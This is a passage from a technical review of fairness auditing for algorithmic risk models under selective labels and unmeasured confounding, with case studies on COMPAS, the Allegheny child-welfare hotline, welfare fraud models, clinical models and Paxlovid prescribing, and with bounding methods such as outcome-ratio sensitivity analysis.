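A provider could therefore meet the documentation rules with complete-case figures. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* warns that accuracy computed only from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. A regulator using such figures could wrongly conclude that a system is accurate enough. The paper describes the same risk in US employment law, where a court may have to decide whether a less discriminatory selection procedure would have served the employer equally well.

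These duties don't apply yet to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments that Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls more cosmetic than real. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the new start date is December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and that the obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight are unchanged. European Parliament Research expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, according to its timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

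### Fraud models in the public sector

Some public agencies have gone beyond selection rates and compared errors between groups. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Its labels were the investigators' conclusions, so they existed only for people whom staff had already chosen to investigate.

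An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The city reweighted the training data, and the gap narrowed in tests. But in a 2023 pilot with new applicants, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other people, and the city abandoned the project. Kallus and Zhou's results suggest that a correction tuned to people whom officials had previously selected may not hold for everyone who applies, which could explain the pilot's results. The results could also be due to chance, because a short pilot yields few confirmed cases in each group.

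The UK Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The department's fairness analysis of February 2024, which the Guardian reported that December, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Here too, staff assign the label when they review a request, so unreviewed requests have none.

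If staff review only the claims that the model refers, the auditor can calculate the false discovery rate (the share of referred people who did nothing wrong) but not the false positive or false negative rate. Two groups can have the same false discovery rate but very different false positive rates. Suppose each group makes 10,000 claims. The model refers 1,000 claims from the first group, of which 300 prove fraudulent, and 200 from the second, of which 60 do. The false discovery rate is 70% in both groups. But if almost all the other claims are honest, the model wrongly refers about 7.2% of honest claimants in the first group and 1.4% in the second. To calculate false positive and false negative rates reliably, an agency needs to check some of the claims that the model doesn't refer, as tax authorities do when they audit returns at random.

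### COMPAS

The best-known audit of a risk model is *Machine Bias*, which Angwin, Larson and colleagues published at ProPublica in 2016. They obtained COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who had a new offence on record within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 or more as a flag. Among defendants with no new offence, COMPAS flagged 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Among those with a new offence, it failed to flag 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants.

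These are observed error rates. Mishler and colleagues used the same data to estimate counterfactual error rates, with pretrial release as the baseline decision. They filtered the data as ProPublica's reporters had done in part of their analysis, which left 5,278 defendants, 3,175 Black and 2,103 white. They counted anyone who left jail within three days of arrest as released. By that rule, judges released 3,645 people and jailed 1,633, with 32% of the Black defendants and 29% of the white defendants jailed.

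They fitted the propensity and outcome models with random forests, a flexible machine-learning method, and used cross-fitting. The models used only race, the flag and four covariates (sex, age, prior crimes and type of charge). They calculated the final estimates on a randomly chosen half of the defendants.

The table compares these estimates with ProPublica's figures and with the observed rates for the 5,278 defendants, tabulated from ProPublica's public file. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

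| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed FPR, ProPublica | 44.9% | 23.5% | 21 |
| Observed FPR, the 5,278 | 42.3% | 22.0% | 20 |
| cFPR | 43% (36 to 49) | 24% (18 to 31) | 19 |
| Observed FNR, ProPublica | 28.0% | 47.7% | −20 |
| Observed FNR, the 5,278 | 28.5% | 49.6% | −21 |
| cFNR | 30% (25 to 35) | 53% (46 to 60) | −23 |

(The paper also lists the two gaps separately, but those rows appear to be interchanged. It gives −24 points for the cFPR and 18 for the cFNR, whereas the group rates imply about 19 and −23.)

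Switching to counterfactual rates doesn't change ProPublica's conclusion. COMPAS still flags a much larger share of Black than white defendants who would not reoffend if released, and it fails to flag a much larger share of white than Black defendants who would. Every observed rate for the 5,278 defendants lies within the confidence interval for its counterfactual counterpart, so the data don't show that the correction made any difference. But the intervals are 10 to 14 percentage points wide, so a difference of several points is still possible.

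One likely reason for the small change is that the follow-up period is long compared with many jail stays. A defendant who spends two weeks in jail before trial has plenty of time to reoffend afterward, so the recorded outcome may often equal $Y^0$. Another likely reason is that similar shares of the two groups spent more than three days in jail. In the invented bail example, where the correction made a large difference, judges detained 40% of one group and 10% of the other, and the detainees had no usable outcome.

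The agreement is some evidence that neither set of figures is badly wrong, because the two methods can be wrong for different reasons. The observed rates are wrong if jail changes what people do later. The corrected rates are wrong if judges acted on relevant information that the four covariates and the flag don't capture, such as a defendant's history of missed court dates. Still, these different errors can happen to produce similar numbers. Mishler and colleagues present the analysis mainly as an illustration of their method, which they then used to shrink both gaps, and not as an assessment of COMPAS.

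### The Allegheny hotline: choosing between two models

In Allegheny County, the choice of evaluation did reverse a conclusion. Coston and colleagues trained two models on the county's records of more than 30,000 hotline calls, both to predict re-referral within six months. They trained the first, here called the *recorded-outcome model*, on all the calls, whether or not the county had investigated. It estimates the risk of re-referral if the county goes on making decisions as it used to. They trained the second, the *baseline model*, only on calls that the county had not investigated, so that it would estimate the risk if nobody investigates. They then evaluated both models in three ways:

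| Evaluation | Which model ranks calls better? | Which model is better calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, all calls | Recorded-outcome model | Recorded-outcome model; the baseline model seems to overestimate risk |
| Uninvestigated calls only | About equal | About equal |
| Doubly robust | Baseline model | Baseline model; the recorded-outcome model underestimates risk |

A county that tested the models against recorded outcomes, as is usual, would have bought the first one. The baseline model looks too pessimistic on that test because it predicts what would happen without an investigation, while many of the recorded outcomes come from families whose risk fell after the county investigated.

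The recorded outcomes were also misleading about racial fairness. The baseline model was poorly calibrated by race when judged against them, which Coston and colleagues attribute to the county having investigated Black families more often. The same model was well calibrated for both groups on the uninvestigated calls and in the doubly robust evaluation. In the latter, it was instead the recorded-outcome model that had a problem, because it underestimated the risk for both Black and white families. An auditor using recorded outcomes would have rejected the better model and also called it racially biased.

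The doubly robust result calls for caution because Coston and colleagues used the baseline model's own predictions as the estimate of μ0 that the method needs. For an investigated call, the pseudo-outcome φ equals that estimate, so the baseline model was partly evaluated against its own predictions. The only check on those predictions comes from the weighted outcomes of uninvestigated calls. If the investigated families were at higher or lower risk for reasons missing from the file, this evaluation would not reveal the error and would make the baseline model look better than it is.

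Coston and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that didn't depend on estimating $Y^0$. After a call, social workers decide whether to investigate, then whether to offer the family services, and then whether to place the child outside the home. If the workers judge risk reasonably well, scores should rise from one stage to the next. The baseline model's scores rose this way, but the recorded-outcome model assigned more high scores to the calls that workers had screened out than to families at any later stage.

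The county was investigating about half of all calls. If it had used the recorded-outcome model to choose the same number, it would have screened out nearly 50% of the cases in which workers eventually placed the child outside the home, about as many as if it had chosen calls at random. The baseline model would have screened out 27% of these cases. The difference between the models was even larger for families the county had accepted for services.

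The researchers also tested how well each model's re-referral score predicted placement among investigated cases, although they had trained neither model to predict placement. The recorded-outcome model had an AUROC of 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.49), slightly worse than the 0.50 expected from random guessing. The baseline model did clearly better, but its score was still modest at 0.62 (0.61 to 0.63). The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.13 for the recorded-outcome model and 0.18 for the baseline model, compared with 0.14 for random guessing.

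The explanation is probably that services and placement prevent some second referrals. Some of the most serious cases then enter the training data as good outcomes, and the recorded-outcome model learns to rate similar families as low risk.

All of these checks judge the models against the workers' decisions, and workers can be wrong or prejudiced. Both models also use the call screeners' ratings of risk and danger as inputs, so some agreement with later decisions is unsurprising. But the shared ratings can't explain why only one model ranks the placed children higher. The checks support the doubly robust evaluation's choice of model but don't confirm its finding on race, since the figures for placed children aren't broken down by group.

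### Error-rate gaps in Allegheny

The result for equalized odds on the same hotline is much less dramatic. Mishler and colleagues trained their own model on uninvestigated calls and flagged the riskiest 25%. The gap between Black and white families was 2 percentage points in cFPR (margin of error 1 point) and 9 points in cFNR (margin of error 8 points).

They call these gaps small and consider this unsurprising, since re-referral rates were similar for Black and white cases (24% and 27%). "Small" fits the cFPR gap better than the cFNR gap, whose confidence interval runs from 1 to 17 points. With an interval that wide, an auditor with a tolerance of 5 points could neither pass nor fail the model. False negatives are also the errors that leave a child at risk without an investigation.

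Coston and colleagues noted that the hotline data were balanced by race in base rates and in true and false positive rates, so they tested fairness corrections only on simulated data. There is therefore no sign that the choice of rate changed the conclusion about equalized odds in Allegheny, although it changed the conclusions about calibration and which model to use. An auditor who checked only for equal error rates could have missed the problem, because a model can underestimate risk for both groups without creating much of a gap in their error rates.

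### A COVID-19 risk model

Hospitals have the same problem as the hotline, because doctors treat the patients they think are in danger. Wastvedt and colleagues audited a model that a large health system in the US Midwest had used during the pandemic to estimate patients' risk of severe COVID-19, defined as intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. Doctors considered the score when deciding whether to transfer a patient to one of the system's dedicated COVID-19 hospitals.

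The audit covered 3,519 adults who tested positive between October 2020 and December 2021. D = 1 meant transferring the patient, so the baseline decision was not to transfer them. The adverse outcome was readmission or death within 30 days, which differs slightly from the outcome the developers trained the model to predict. Wastvedt and colleagues flagged patients who scored above 0.15, roughly the riskiest fifth. They compared six groups, formed by combining two age brackets (54 and under, 55 and over) with three racial categories (white, Black and other).

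The researchers estimated the rates by weighting. Their propensity model used other illnesses, recent prescriptions, earlier emergency visits, and the laboratory results and vital signs recorded in the first 48 hours. They chose a simple regression over a random forest because it made the weighted patients who had not been transferred more similar to the whole population. Only 19 patients, whom they excluded, had an estimated propensity above 0.7. Overlap was therefore much less of a concern than in Allegheny, where screeners were nearly certain to investigate a fifth of the calls.

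With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the u-values were large for the average and maximum gaps between groups, so the audit could not rule out unfairness above the tolerance. A third measure, the variance of the gaps, passed. Most of the disparity was between older and younger patients, with smaller differences by race within each age bracket. The sample was 79% white, and the intervals for some of the smaller groups were very wide. For younger Black patients, there were too few cases for the resampling method to produce a confidence interval for the cFNR.

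Wastvedt and colleagues apply the decision-based rates to a deployed model but don't report the observed rates alongside them, so readers can't tell whether a conventional audit would have reached a different conclusion.

### Clinical audits from 2026

Neher and Wolfson applied their unfairness tree, which uses estimates of $Y^0$, to six models that predict death among patients in GUSTO-I, a large heart-attack trial. They had built the models for the study, and hospitals were not using them. They searched for differences in calibration, true positive rates and precision, and found different patterns of groups for each measure. Age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class, which grades the signs of heart failure, were consistently associated with differences in performance. Three of these four variables are clinical or related to age, so an audit limited to race and sex would have missed much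 of what they found.

Other recent audits use the terms "cFPR" and "cFNR" for different quantities. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, tested replications of two published models on data from All of Us, a US research program that collects health records. The first model predicts bleeding within 90 days among 12,850 people taking a common type of antidepressant, and the second predicts stroke within two years among 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In both cases, the counterfactual is a random reassignment of race and gender, and the calculation does not include a treatment decision D.

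For the stroke model, the largest observed gap between groups formed by race and gender was 10.3 points in the false positive rate and 9.4 points in the true positive rate. The u-values were close to zero, and Souligne and Subbian conclude that little unfairness is attributable to group membership. However, they set the tolerance at 10 points. Shuffled labels produce some gap by chance, so a real gap of about 10 points would almost never exceed the shuffled gap by 10 points. The u-values therefore support only the weaker claim that the gaps were not far above the tolerance.

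The bleeding models had very low false positive rates in every group, partly because only 5.2% of patients had a bleed. The u-values for the average gap in false negative rates ranged from 0.14 to 0.315. Souligne and Subbian describe this as modest unfairness and note that the groups' confidence intervals overlap. However, all of these values are too high to pass the original u-value test at the usual cutoff of 0.05.

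The difference between the two kinds of counterfactual matters for the stroke model. Doctors often prescribe anticoagulants to people with atrial fibrillation to prevent strokes. If they prescribed them more often to white patients than to equally ill Black patients, more of the white patients whom the model correctly flagged would avoid a stroke and appear in the records as false positives. Shuffling race and gender would not correct this. An auditor would have to define D as the prescription, collect the information doctors used to decide, and estimate who would have had a stroke without the drug.

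The first demonstration of *FairLogue* audits a model that predicts which glaucoma patients will have surgery within six months. The model correctly flagged 78% of the white women who had surgery but only 45% of the white men, a gap of 33 points. The largest gap was only 8 points by race alone and 17 by gender alone. After shuffling the group labels, the software returned u-values near zero, and *FairLogue* concludes that the gaps can't be attributed with confidence to the model's dependence on group membership. This part of the software has no baseline decision, and the label, surgery, is itself a treatment decision, so the apparent reversal doesn't come from replacing Y with $Y^0$. *FairLogue* also warns that u-values tend toward zero whenever group and outcome are only weakly related, so a low value may not mean that a model is fair.

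For the component of *FairLogue* that does handle treatment decisions, the paper prints this formula for the empirical cFPR:

$$\frac{E[S(1-Y)(1-D)]}{E[(1-Y)(1-D)]}$$

The printed formula lacks the weights $1/(1-\pi)$ and the restriction to one group, so it gives the complete-case false positive rate for the whole population. Anyone using the software should check that the code includes the weights before reporting its output as a counterfactual rate.

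*Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, a Scottish audit, uses "counterfactual" in another sense. It examines SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency admission. One of the audit's measures compares a group's scores with those of a hypothetical group from another demographic with similar medical histories. Its measures of discrimination and calibration use recorded admissions, so they are open to outcome bias if doctors act on high scores.

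## What if past decisions used information the auditor cannot see?

Unconfoundedness fails when judges act on relevant information that isn't in the court's file, such as a defendant's behavior at the bail hearing. Statisticians call this *unmeasured confounding*. If judges jail the people who behave worst, and courtroom behavior predicts offending, then released defendants are less likely to offend than the detainees whose outcomes a corrected audit uses them to estimate.

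In the bail example, the corrected audit put group A's cFPR at 35.0% and its cFNR at 23.6%. It assumed that detainees would have offended as often as released defendants with the same flag status. If detainees would really have offended 1.25 times as often as those defendants, the true cFPR is 31.4% and the true cFNR is 21.9%, so the audit overstated both. Three-quarters of the detainees had a flag, and the audit counted some of their correct flags as false positives.

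The bias can also go the other way. Courtroom behavior may matter most when the file suggests low risk, since a judge needs some reason to jail a defendant whom the model did not flag. Suppose only the unflagged detainees differ, and they would have offended three times as often as unflagged released defendants. The true rates are then 36.5% and 30.0%, both higher than the audit's estimates.

The direction of the audit's error depends on how often the model flagged the people whom the audit wrongly counted as harmless. In group A, the audit overstates the cFPR if the model flagged more than 35.0% (the estimated cFPR) of them. It overstates the cFNR if the model flagged more than 76.4% (one minus the estimated cFNR) of them.

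All of this assumes that judges read people well. A judge who mistakes nervousness for hostility may detain people who are safer than those released, in which case each of these biases changes sign. Hidden information also distorts the comparison between groups, because judges detained 40% of group A but only 10% of group B. If detainees in both groups would have offended 1.25 times as often as the audit assumed, the cFPR gap is 8.3 points instead of 10.9.

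### Bounds that assume nothing about the detainees

An auditor who refuses to guess about the detainees can still calculate the lowest and highest rates that fit the records. The cFPR is lowest if the model was right about every detainee, so that all the flagged ones would have offended and none of the others would. It is highest if the model was wrong about every detainee. For group a, the two limits are:

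$$\text{lowest} = \frac{P(S=1,D=0,Y=0 \mid A=a)}{P(D=0,Y=0 \mid A=a)+P(S=0,D=1 \mid A=a)}$$

$$\text{highest} = \frac{P(S=1,D=0,Y=0 \mid A=a)+P(S=1,D=1 \mid A=a)}{P(D=0,Y=0 \mid A=a)+P(S=1,D=1 \mid A=a)}$$

In group A, 450 released defendants did not offend, and the model flagged 90 of them. It also flagged 300 of the 400 detainees. The cFPR therefore lies between 90/550, or 16.4%, and 390/750, or 52.0%. The same calculation for group B gives 140/720, or 19.4%, and 220/780, or 28.2%. Group A's rate minus group B's could be anything from −11.8 to 32.6 percentage points, so we can't tell from the records alone which group has the higher cFPR. The cFNR is also uncertain, ranging from 13.3% to 64.0% for group A and from 28.6% to 45.5% for group B.

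These are called *worst-case bounds*, and they go back to work that the economist Charles Manski began in 1989. They assume consistency but not unconfoundedness or positivity, so they also cover defendants whom the law bars from release. Their width depends on how many outcomes are missing, which is why group A's range for the cFPR is 36 points wide and group B's is only 9. They might be useful to a bank that refuses 5% of its applicants, but they are too wide to be useful to a court that jails 40% of one group.

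Some narrower questions can still be answered. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, compare a proposed decision policy with the existing one and show that the analyst can safely ignore part of the uncertainty. Intuitively, if both policies would treat a detainee the same way, that person's unknown outcome affects both policies' scores equally and cancels out of the comparison. Unknown outcomes don't cancel in a comparison of groups A and B, because the groups contain different people.

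As part of a study of the fairness-accuracy frontier, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* tests whether a better model than the existing one exists. It assumes the worst case for a rival model by filling in every missing outcome with whatever value makes the existing model right. If the rival is still more accurate for both groups, and its gap in flag rates between them is no larger, then it is better whatever the missing outcomes were.

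Two other recent papers bound different quantities. Rho and colleagues audit COMPAS by changing the defendant's race rather than the judge's decision, and use a Bayesian method to find bounds that hold with high confidence. Their bounds were tight enough to reveal a positive "spurious" effect of being African American on the score, meaning an association that race itself does not cause. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) bounds the effect of decisions made with a model's help. Its method uses wider bounds when the correct label is missing for some people, as it can be for failure to appear in court. The method also requires the labeled people to cover the same range of characteristics as the whole population, which amounts to a positivity condition.

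### Limiting how different the detainees can be

Worst-case bounds allow for absurd possibilities, such as that no flagged detainee would have offended if released, even though half of the flagged defendants whom judges released did. An auditor can rule these out by assuming a limit on how far the detainees' offence rate, had they been released, would differ from that of released defendants in the same group with the same flag. The table shows the bail example under four assumptions, each of which limits the ratio of the detainees' rate to the released defendants' rate.

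| Ratio of detainees' offence rate to released defendants' | cFPR, group A | cFPR, group B | cFNR, group A | cFNR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything possible | 16.4–52.0% | 19.4–28.2% | 13.3–64.0% | 28.6–45.5% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 26.7–41.8% | 22.1–25.9% | 17.6–33.0% | 31.7–37.7% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 27.0–35.4% | 22.2–24.1% | 19.1–25.3% | 32.0–34.8% |
| Exactly 1 (unconfoundedness) | 35.0% | 24.1% | 23.6% | 34.5% |

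Half of the flagged defendants released in group A offended, so the assumption in the second row is that between 25% and 75% of the group's flagged detainees would have offended if released. Combining 75% with the lowest allowed rate for unflagged detainees, 7.1%, gives the lowest cFPR, 165/617.9, or 26.7%. The two groups' cFPR ranges no longer overlap, so the model wrongly flags a larger share of harmless people in group A under any combination of rates the assumption allows. The cFNR ranges still overlap slightly.

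This conclusion barely holds when the ratio can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, because the cFPR ranges meet once it can be anywhere from about 0.46 to 1.54. The gap in cFPR is at least 0.8 points in the second row, but with 1,000 defendants per group, the margin of sampling error on the gap was about 5.5 points under unconfoundedness. If the margin stays near that size, an auditor could be confident of a gap only if the ratio is limited to between roughly 0.7 and 1.3.

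However, the scenario that nearly closes the gap is strange. Among flagged defendants, judges would have to be good at spotting danger in group A and worse than chance in group B, and the reverse would have to hold among unflagged defendants. An auditor who believes that judges' private impressions were at least not misleading can use the third row, which assumes that detainees are never safer than comparable released defendants. Both comparisons are then clear, and the cFPR ranges do not overlap until the upper limit on the ratio reaches about 1.65.

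### The confounding function

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. The paper has gone through several drafts, and Rambachan (2026) lists it as forthcoming in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*. It starts from a *confounding function*, which in the notation used here is:

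$$\delta(x) = P(Y^0=1 \mid D=1, X=x) - P(Y^0=1 \mid D=0, X=x)$$

δ(x) is the baseline risk of people who received the intervention minus that of people who did not, among those with the same characteristics x (including group and flag). The overall baseline risk for these people is μ0(x) + π(x)δ(x), because a share π(x) of them received the intervention. The auditor doesn't know δ(x), so they choose two *bounding functions*, which give a lower and an upper limit on it for each x. Under unconfoundedness, both limits are zero. In the worst case, they are −μ0(x) and 1 − μ0(x), so the baseline risk of people who received the intervention can be anything from 0 to 1.

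The ratios in the bail example are a third choice. Rambachan and colleagues call these limits nonparametric outcome bounds, and they are easier to remember as outcome-ratio bounds:

$$(\underline{\Gamma}-1)\,\mu_0(x) \;\le\; \delta(x) \;\le\; (\overline{\Gamma}-1)\,\mu_0(x)$$

The second row of the table has $\underline{\Gamma}=0.5$ and $\overline{\Gamma}=1.5$. With large ratios, the auditor has to cap the risk at 1, because otherwise a flagged detainee in group A could be assigned a 125% chance of offending. Rambachan and colleagues point out that researchers had been doing something similar informally. In a 2018 bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues tried different assumptions about how often detainees would miss court compared with released defendants. Lenders adjust the default rate of accepted applicants to guess the rate among rejected applicants. The ratio version lets the adjustment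 vary with each person's characteristics.

A fourth choice uses a *proxy outcome*, an outcome related to $Y^0$ that the auditor can see for everybody. For instance, a bank may know whether a refused applicant defaulted on a credit card. The auditor assumes that the proxy agrees with the true outcome as often among refused applicants as among borrowers with the same characteristics. Let q be that rate of agreement and p the share of refused applicants with a bad proxy outcome. If p exceeds neither q nor 1 − q, the refused applicants' default rate lies between 1 − q − p and 1 − q + p.

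For example, suppose card defaults and loan defaults agree for 95% of borrowers, and 4% of similar refused applicants defaulted on a card. If the agreement rate is the same for the refused applicants, the two outcomes disagree for 5% of them. At one extreme, all the card defaulters would have repaid the loan and another 1% of the applicants would have defaulted on it. At the other, all the card defaulters would also have defaulted on the loan, along with another 5%. The refused applicants' loan default rate would therefore be between 1% and 9%, which is a useful range. But the agreement rate might not carry over, and the bank can't check it for anyone it turned away. A person whom every lender refuses also has no card to default on.

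Rambachan and colleagues also derive bounding functions from randomly assigned judges.

### Why error rates need a special calculation

Once the auditor has chosen limits on δ, the cFPR for group a is:

$$\text{cFPR} = \frac{E[\,S\,(1-\mu_0-\pi\delta) \mid A=a\,]}{E[\,1-\mu_0-\pi\delta \mid A=a\,]}$$

The unknown δ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the cFPR, so the auditor cannot pick the worst value of δ one person at a time. That works only for a measure such as mean squared error, where each person contributes separately. Finding the largest or smallest cFPR is a *linear-fractional program*, which optimizes a ratio of two linear expressions subject to linear constraints. A standard change of variables turns it into an ordinary linear program, which software can solve quickly.

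With a yes-or-no flag, the solution is known in advance. The cFPR is largest when δ is at its lower limit for everyone who is flagged and at its upper limit for everyone else, and smallest when these limits are swapped. Generalized error rates use the score itself, so they require the general program.

To estimate the bounds, Rambachan and colleagues split the data into three parts. They fit models of μ0 and π on the first, use these to estimate the limits on δ in the second, and solve the program on the third. The error in the estimated bounds includes a term that shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, the product of the errors in μ0 and π, and the error from estimating the limits. This last term can make the bounds converge more slowly than a doubly robust estimate of the rate under unconfoundedness. In 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 people each, the estimated bounds on a true positive rate were off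 by no more than 0.3 percentage points on average. Rambachan and colleagues also prove that standard confidence intervals are valid in large samples for mean squared error and similar measures, but for error rates they prove only how fast the estimated bounds converge.

### An Australian bank's loan applications

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications made to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third became loans, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The rest did not become loans because the bank refused the application or the applicant turned down the bank's offer, perhaps for a better one from a competitor. The data do not fully record what led to either decision. The researchers assumed that the applicants with missing outcomes were at least as risky as comparable borrowers ($\underline{\Gamma}=1$)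 and varied the upper ratio. These figures come from the May 2024 draft.

A conventional credit score trained only on funded loans had an AUROC of 0.637 under unconfoundedness. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar funded ones, the AUROC could be between 0.575 and 0.705. The assumption also affects who gets credit. A new score was built from the upper limit on each applicant's risk, allowing unfunded applicants to be up to twice as likely to default. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, the new and conventional scores would lead to different decisions on 10.1% of all applications.

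For the fairness comparison, Rambachan and colleagues divided applicants at the median income. Under unconfoundedness, the score's mean squared error was 0.169 for lower-income applicants, 24.2% larger than the 0.136 for higher-income applicants. The two groups' error ranges first overlapped when the upper ratio reached 1.69, which they call the *breakdown* level. They conclude that anyone who wants to rule out the disparity has to argue that the missing applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

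The 1.69 figure somewhat overstates how easily hidden risk could eliminate the disparity. The ranges meet at 1.69 only if the missing higher-income applicants were 1.69 times as risky as similar borrowers while the missing lower-income applicants were no riskier than similar borrowers. If hidden risk raised default rates by the same proportion in both groups, the disparity would probably remain at much larger ratios.

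But the disparity may be weak evidence about the quality of the score. Only 2% of loans defaulted, so a score that gave every applicant a 2% risk would have a mean squared error of about 0.02, the square root of which is 0.14. The reported figures therefore appear to be square roots. When the outcome is rare and the score is weak, this measure depends mostly on the default rate, so lower-income applicants may have had larger errors simply because they defaulted more often.

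The error rates support that reading. Under unconfoundedness, the AUROC, which combines the true and false positive rates at every threshold, was 0.616 for lower-income applicants and 0.603 for higher-income ones. With ratios up to 1.25, the ranges for the two groups were almost the same, 0.581 to 0.654 and 0.567 to 0.653. An auditor checking equalized odds would have found no clear disparity to test, so the 1.69 is not evidence about gaps in cFPR or cFNR.

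### Data from before the treatment existed

Sometimes an auditor can learn $Y^0$ from a time when nobody could receive the intervention. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, use such data to audit doctors' decisions. They ask what share of the patients who would die without a treatment receive it, and whether that share is the same across groups:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y^0=1, A=a)$$

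Byun and colleagues call this the treatment rate among the needy. If we treat the decision itself as the flag, this rate is one minus the decision's cFNR.

Before a drug reaches the market, every recorded outcome is $Y^0$, so the records show how often patients of each kind die untreated. These rates limit how many of the patients treated later would have died without the drug, though they don't identify which ones. In the paper's example, 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment, and doctors treat 50. At worst, the doctors treated all 10 patients who would have survived anyway, so only 40 of the treated patients needed the drug. At best, all 50 needed it. The treatment rate among patients who needed the drug is therefore between 40/90 (44%) and 50/90 (56%), whatever hidden information the doctors used.

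Those bounds are narrow because nearly everyone in the example needs the drug. If half the patients would die without it and doctors treat half, the bounds run from 0% to 100%. Covariates can narrow them again. Suppose there are 100 old patients and 100 young ones. Old patients have a 90% chance of dying without the drug and a 90% chance of being treated, and young patients have a 10% chance of each. Doctors must then have treated at least 80 of the 90 old patients who needed the drug. Since 100 patients needed it across both groups, the treatment rate among those who needed it is at least 80%.

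The method relies on two assumptions to connect the periods. Patients with the same covariates must have the same untreated risk before and after the drug arrives. Within each group, the patients who would die must also have the same mix of covariates in both periods. The bounds take the tighter of two limits for each kind of patient and then average the results across patients, so the usual confidence intervals also require that the two limits are rarely almost equal.

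### Who received Paxlovid?

Byun and colleagues used the method to study Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, with death as the adverse outcome. They selected eligible outpatients with a positive test from the records of about 7.1 million people with confirmed infections at 76 US centers. With no limit on confounding, the bounds were useless. Few outpatients die of COVID-19, and doctors treated a larger share than would have died without the drug, so they could have treated all of the patients who needed it or none.

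The researchers then limited the influence of hidden information with a parameter γ:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} \le \frac{P(D=1 \mid Y^0=0, X)}{P(D=1 \mid Y^0=1, X)} \le \gamma$$

Among patients whose records look alike, γ = 1 means that those who would die and those who would survive are equally likely to get the drug, so there is no confounding. With γ = 1.2, one group can be up to 1.2 times as likely to get it as the other.

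The bounds for Black and white patients did not overlap for γ up to 1.11, and those for Black and Asian patients did not overlap for γ up to 1.21. In both comparisons, Black patients who would have died without the drug were less likely to receive it.

When deaths are rare, each limit is roughly the treatment rate multiplied or divided by γ. For the ranges not to overlap at any γ up to 1.11, the rate for white patients must be at least about 1.23 (1.11 squared) times the rate for Black patients. Confounding of 1.11 could close a gap of that size only if it made Black patients who would die more likely to get the drug and white patients who would die less likely to get it. If it affected only one group, it would need a strength of about 1.23 to close the gap.

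The comparison between periods is one weak point. Paxlovid reached US patients in December 2021, just as the milder Omicron variant was spreading, so the untreated risk of death probably changed. A general fall in that risk matters little here, because limits that rely on γ hardly depend on it when deaths are rare. A change in who was at risk would matter more.

### How can anyone justify a value for the parameter?

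Byun and colleagues say that γ is an assumption and can't be estimated from the data. The same is true of Γ. This is the main objection to sensitivity analysis, because an auditor can choose a small value to confirm a disparity or a large one to dismiss it.

A parameter is more useful if people who know the institution can judge it. Rambachan and colleagues prefer Γ, which concerns outcomes, to γ, which concerns decisions, because it is hard to reason about how hidden factors influenced the choices of past judges, doctors or loan applicants. They also show that several popular models of the decision imply outcome-ratio bounds for particular values of Γ, so an auditor can convert assumptions about decisions into bounds on outcomes.

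In the bail example, suppose flagged detainees in group A would have offended 1.5 times as often as flagged released defendants. Then judges detained 71% of the flagged defendants who would offend and 45% of those who would not, although the file showed no difference between them. Someone who has watched bail hearings could have an opinion about whether judges are that perceptive, but few people would have one about whether Γ is 1.5.

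*Benchmarking* is a more systematic method. The auditor takes a factor that the records do contain, pretends that it is missing, and measures how much confounding its absence would cause. Byun and colleagues chose diabetes, which raises the risk of severe COVID-19. They trained a model to predict treatment, switched each patient's diabetes status with everything else fixed, and found that the predicted chance of treatment changed by a factor of at most 1.09. Since the disparity between Black and white patients persisted under confounding of up to a factor of 1.11, they conclude that only a hidden factor more influential than diabetes could account for it.

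An auditor can do the same for bail. In an earlier version of the example, the court's file also contained defendants' records of violence, and using them raised the expected offence rate among group A's flagged detainees from 50% to 67.5%. Without these records, Γ for these defendants would have been 1.35. The finding that the model wrongly flags harmless members of group A more often would still hold if there were another hidden factor of that strength, because the ranges do not meet until Γ reaches 1.54.

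The benchmark is a fair comparison for a single hidden factor. If that factor changes the chance of treatment by at most 9%, and doctors had no other hidden information about who would die, then γ can't exceed 1.09. But doctors can act on several hidden factors at once. Two independent factors, each as influential as diabetes, could together produce a γ of up to 1.19 (1.09 squared). That is more than the 1.11 at which the result for Black and white patients no longer holds, but less than the 1.21 for Black and Asian patients.

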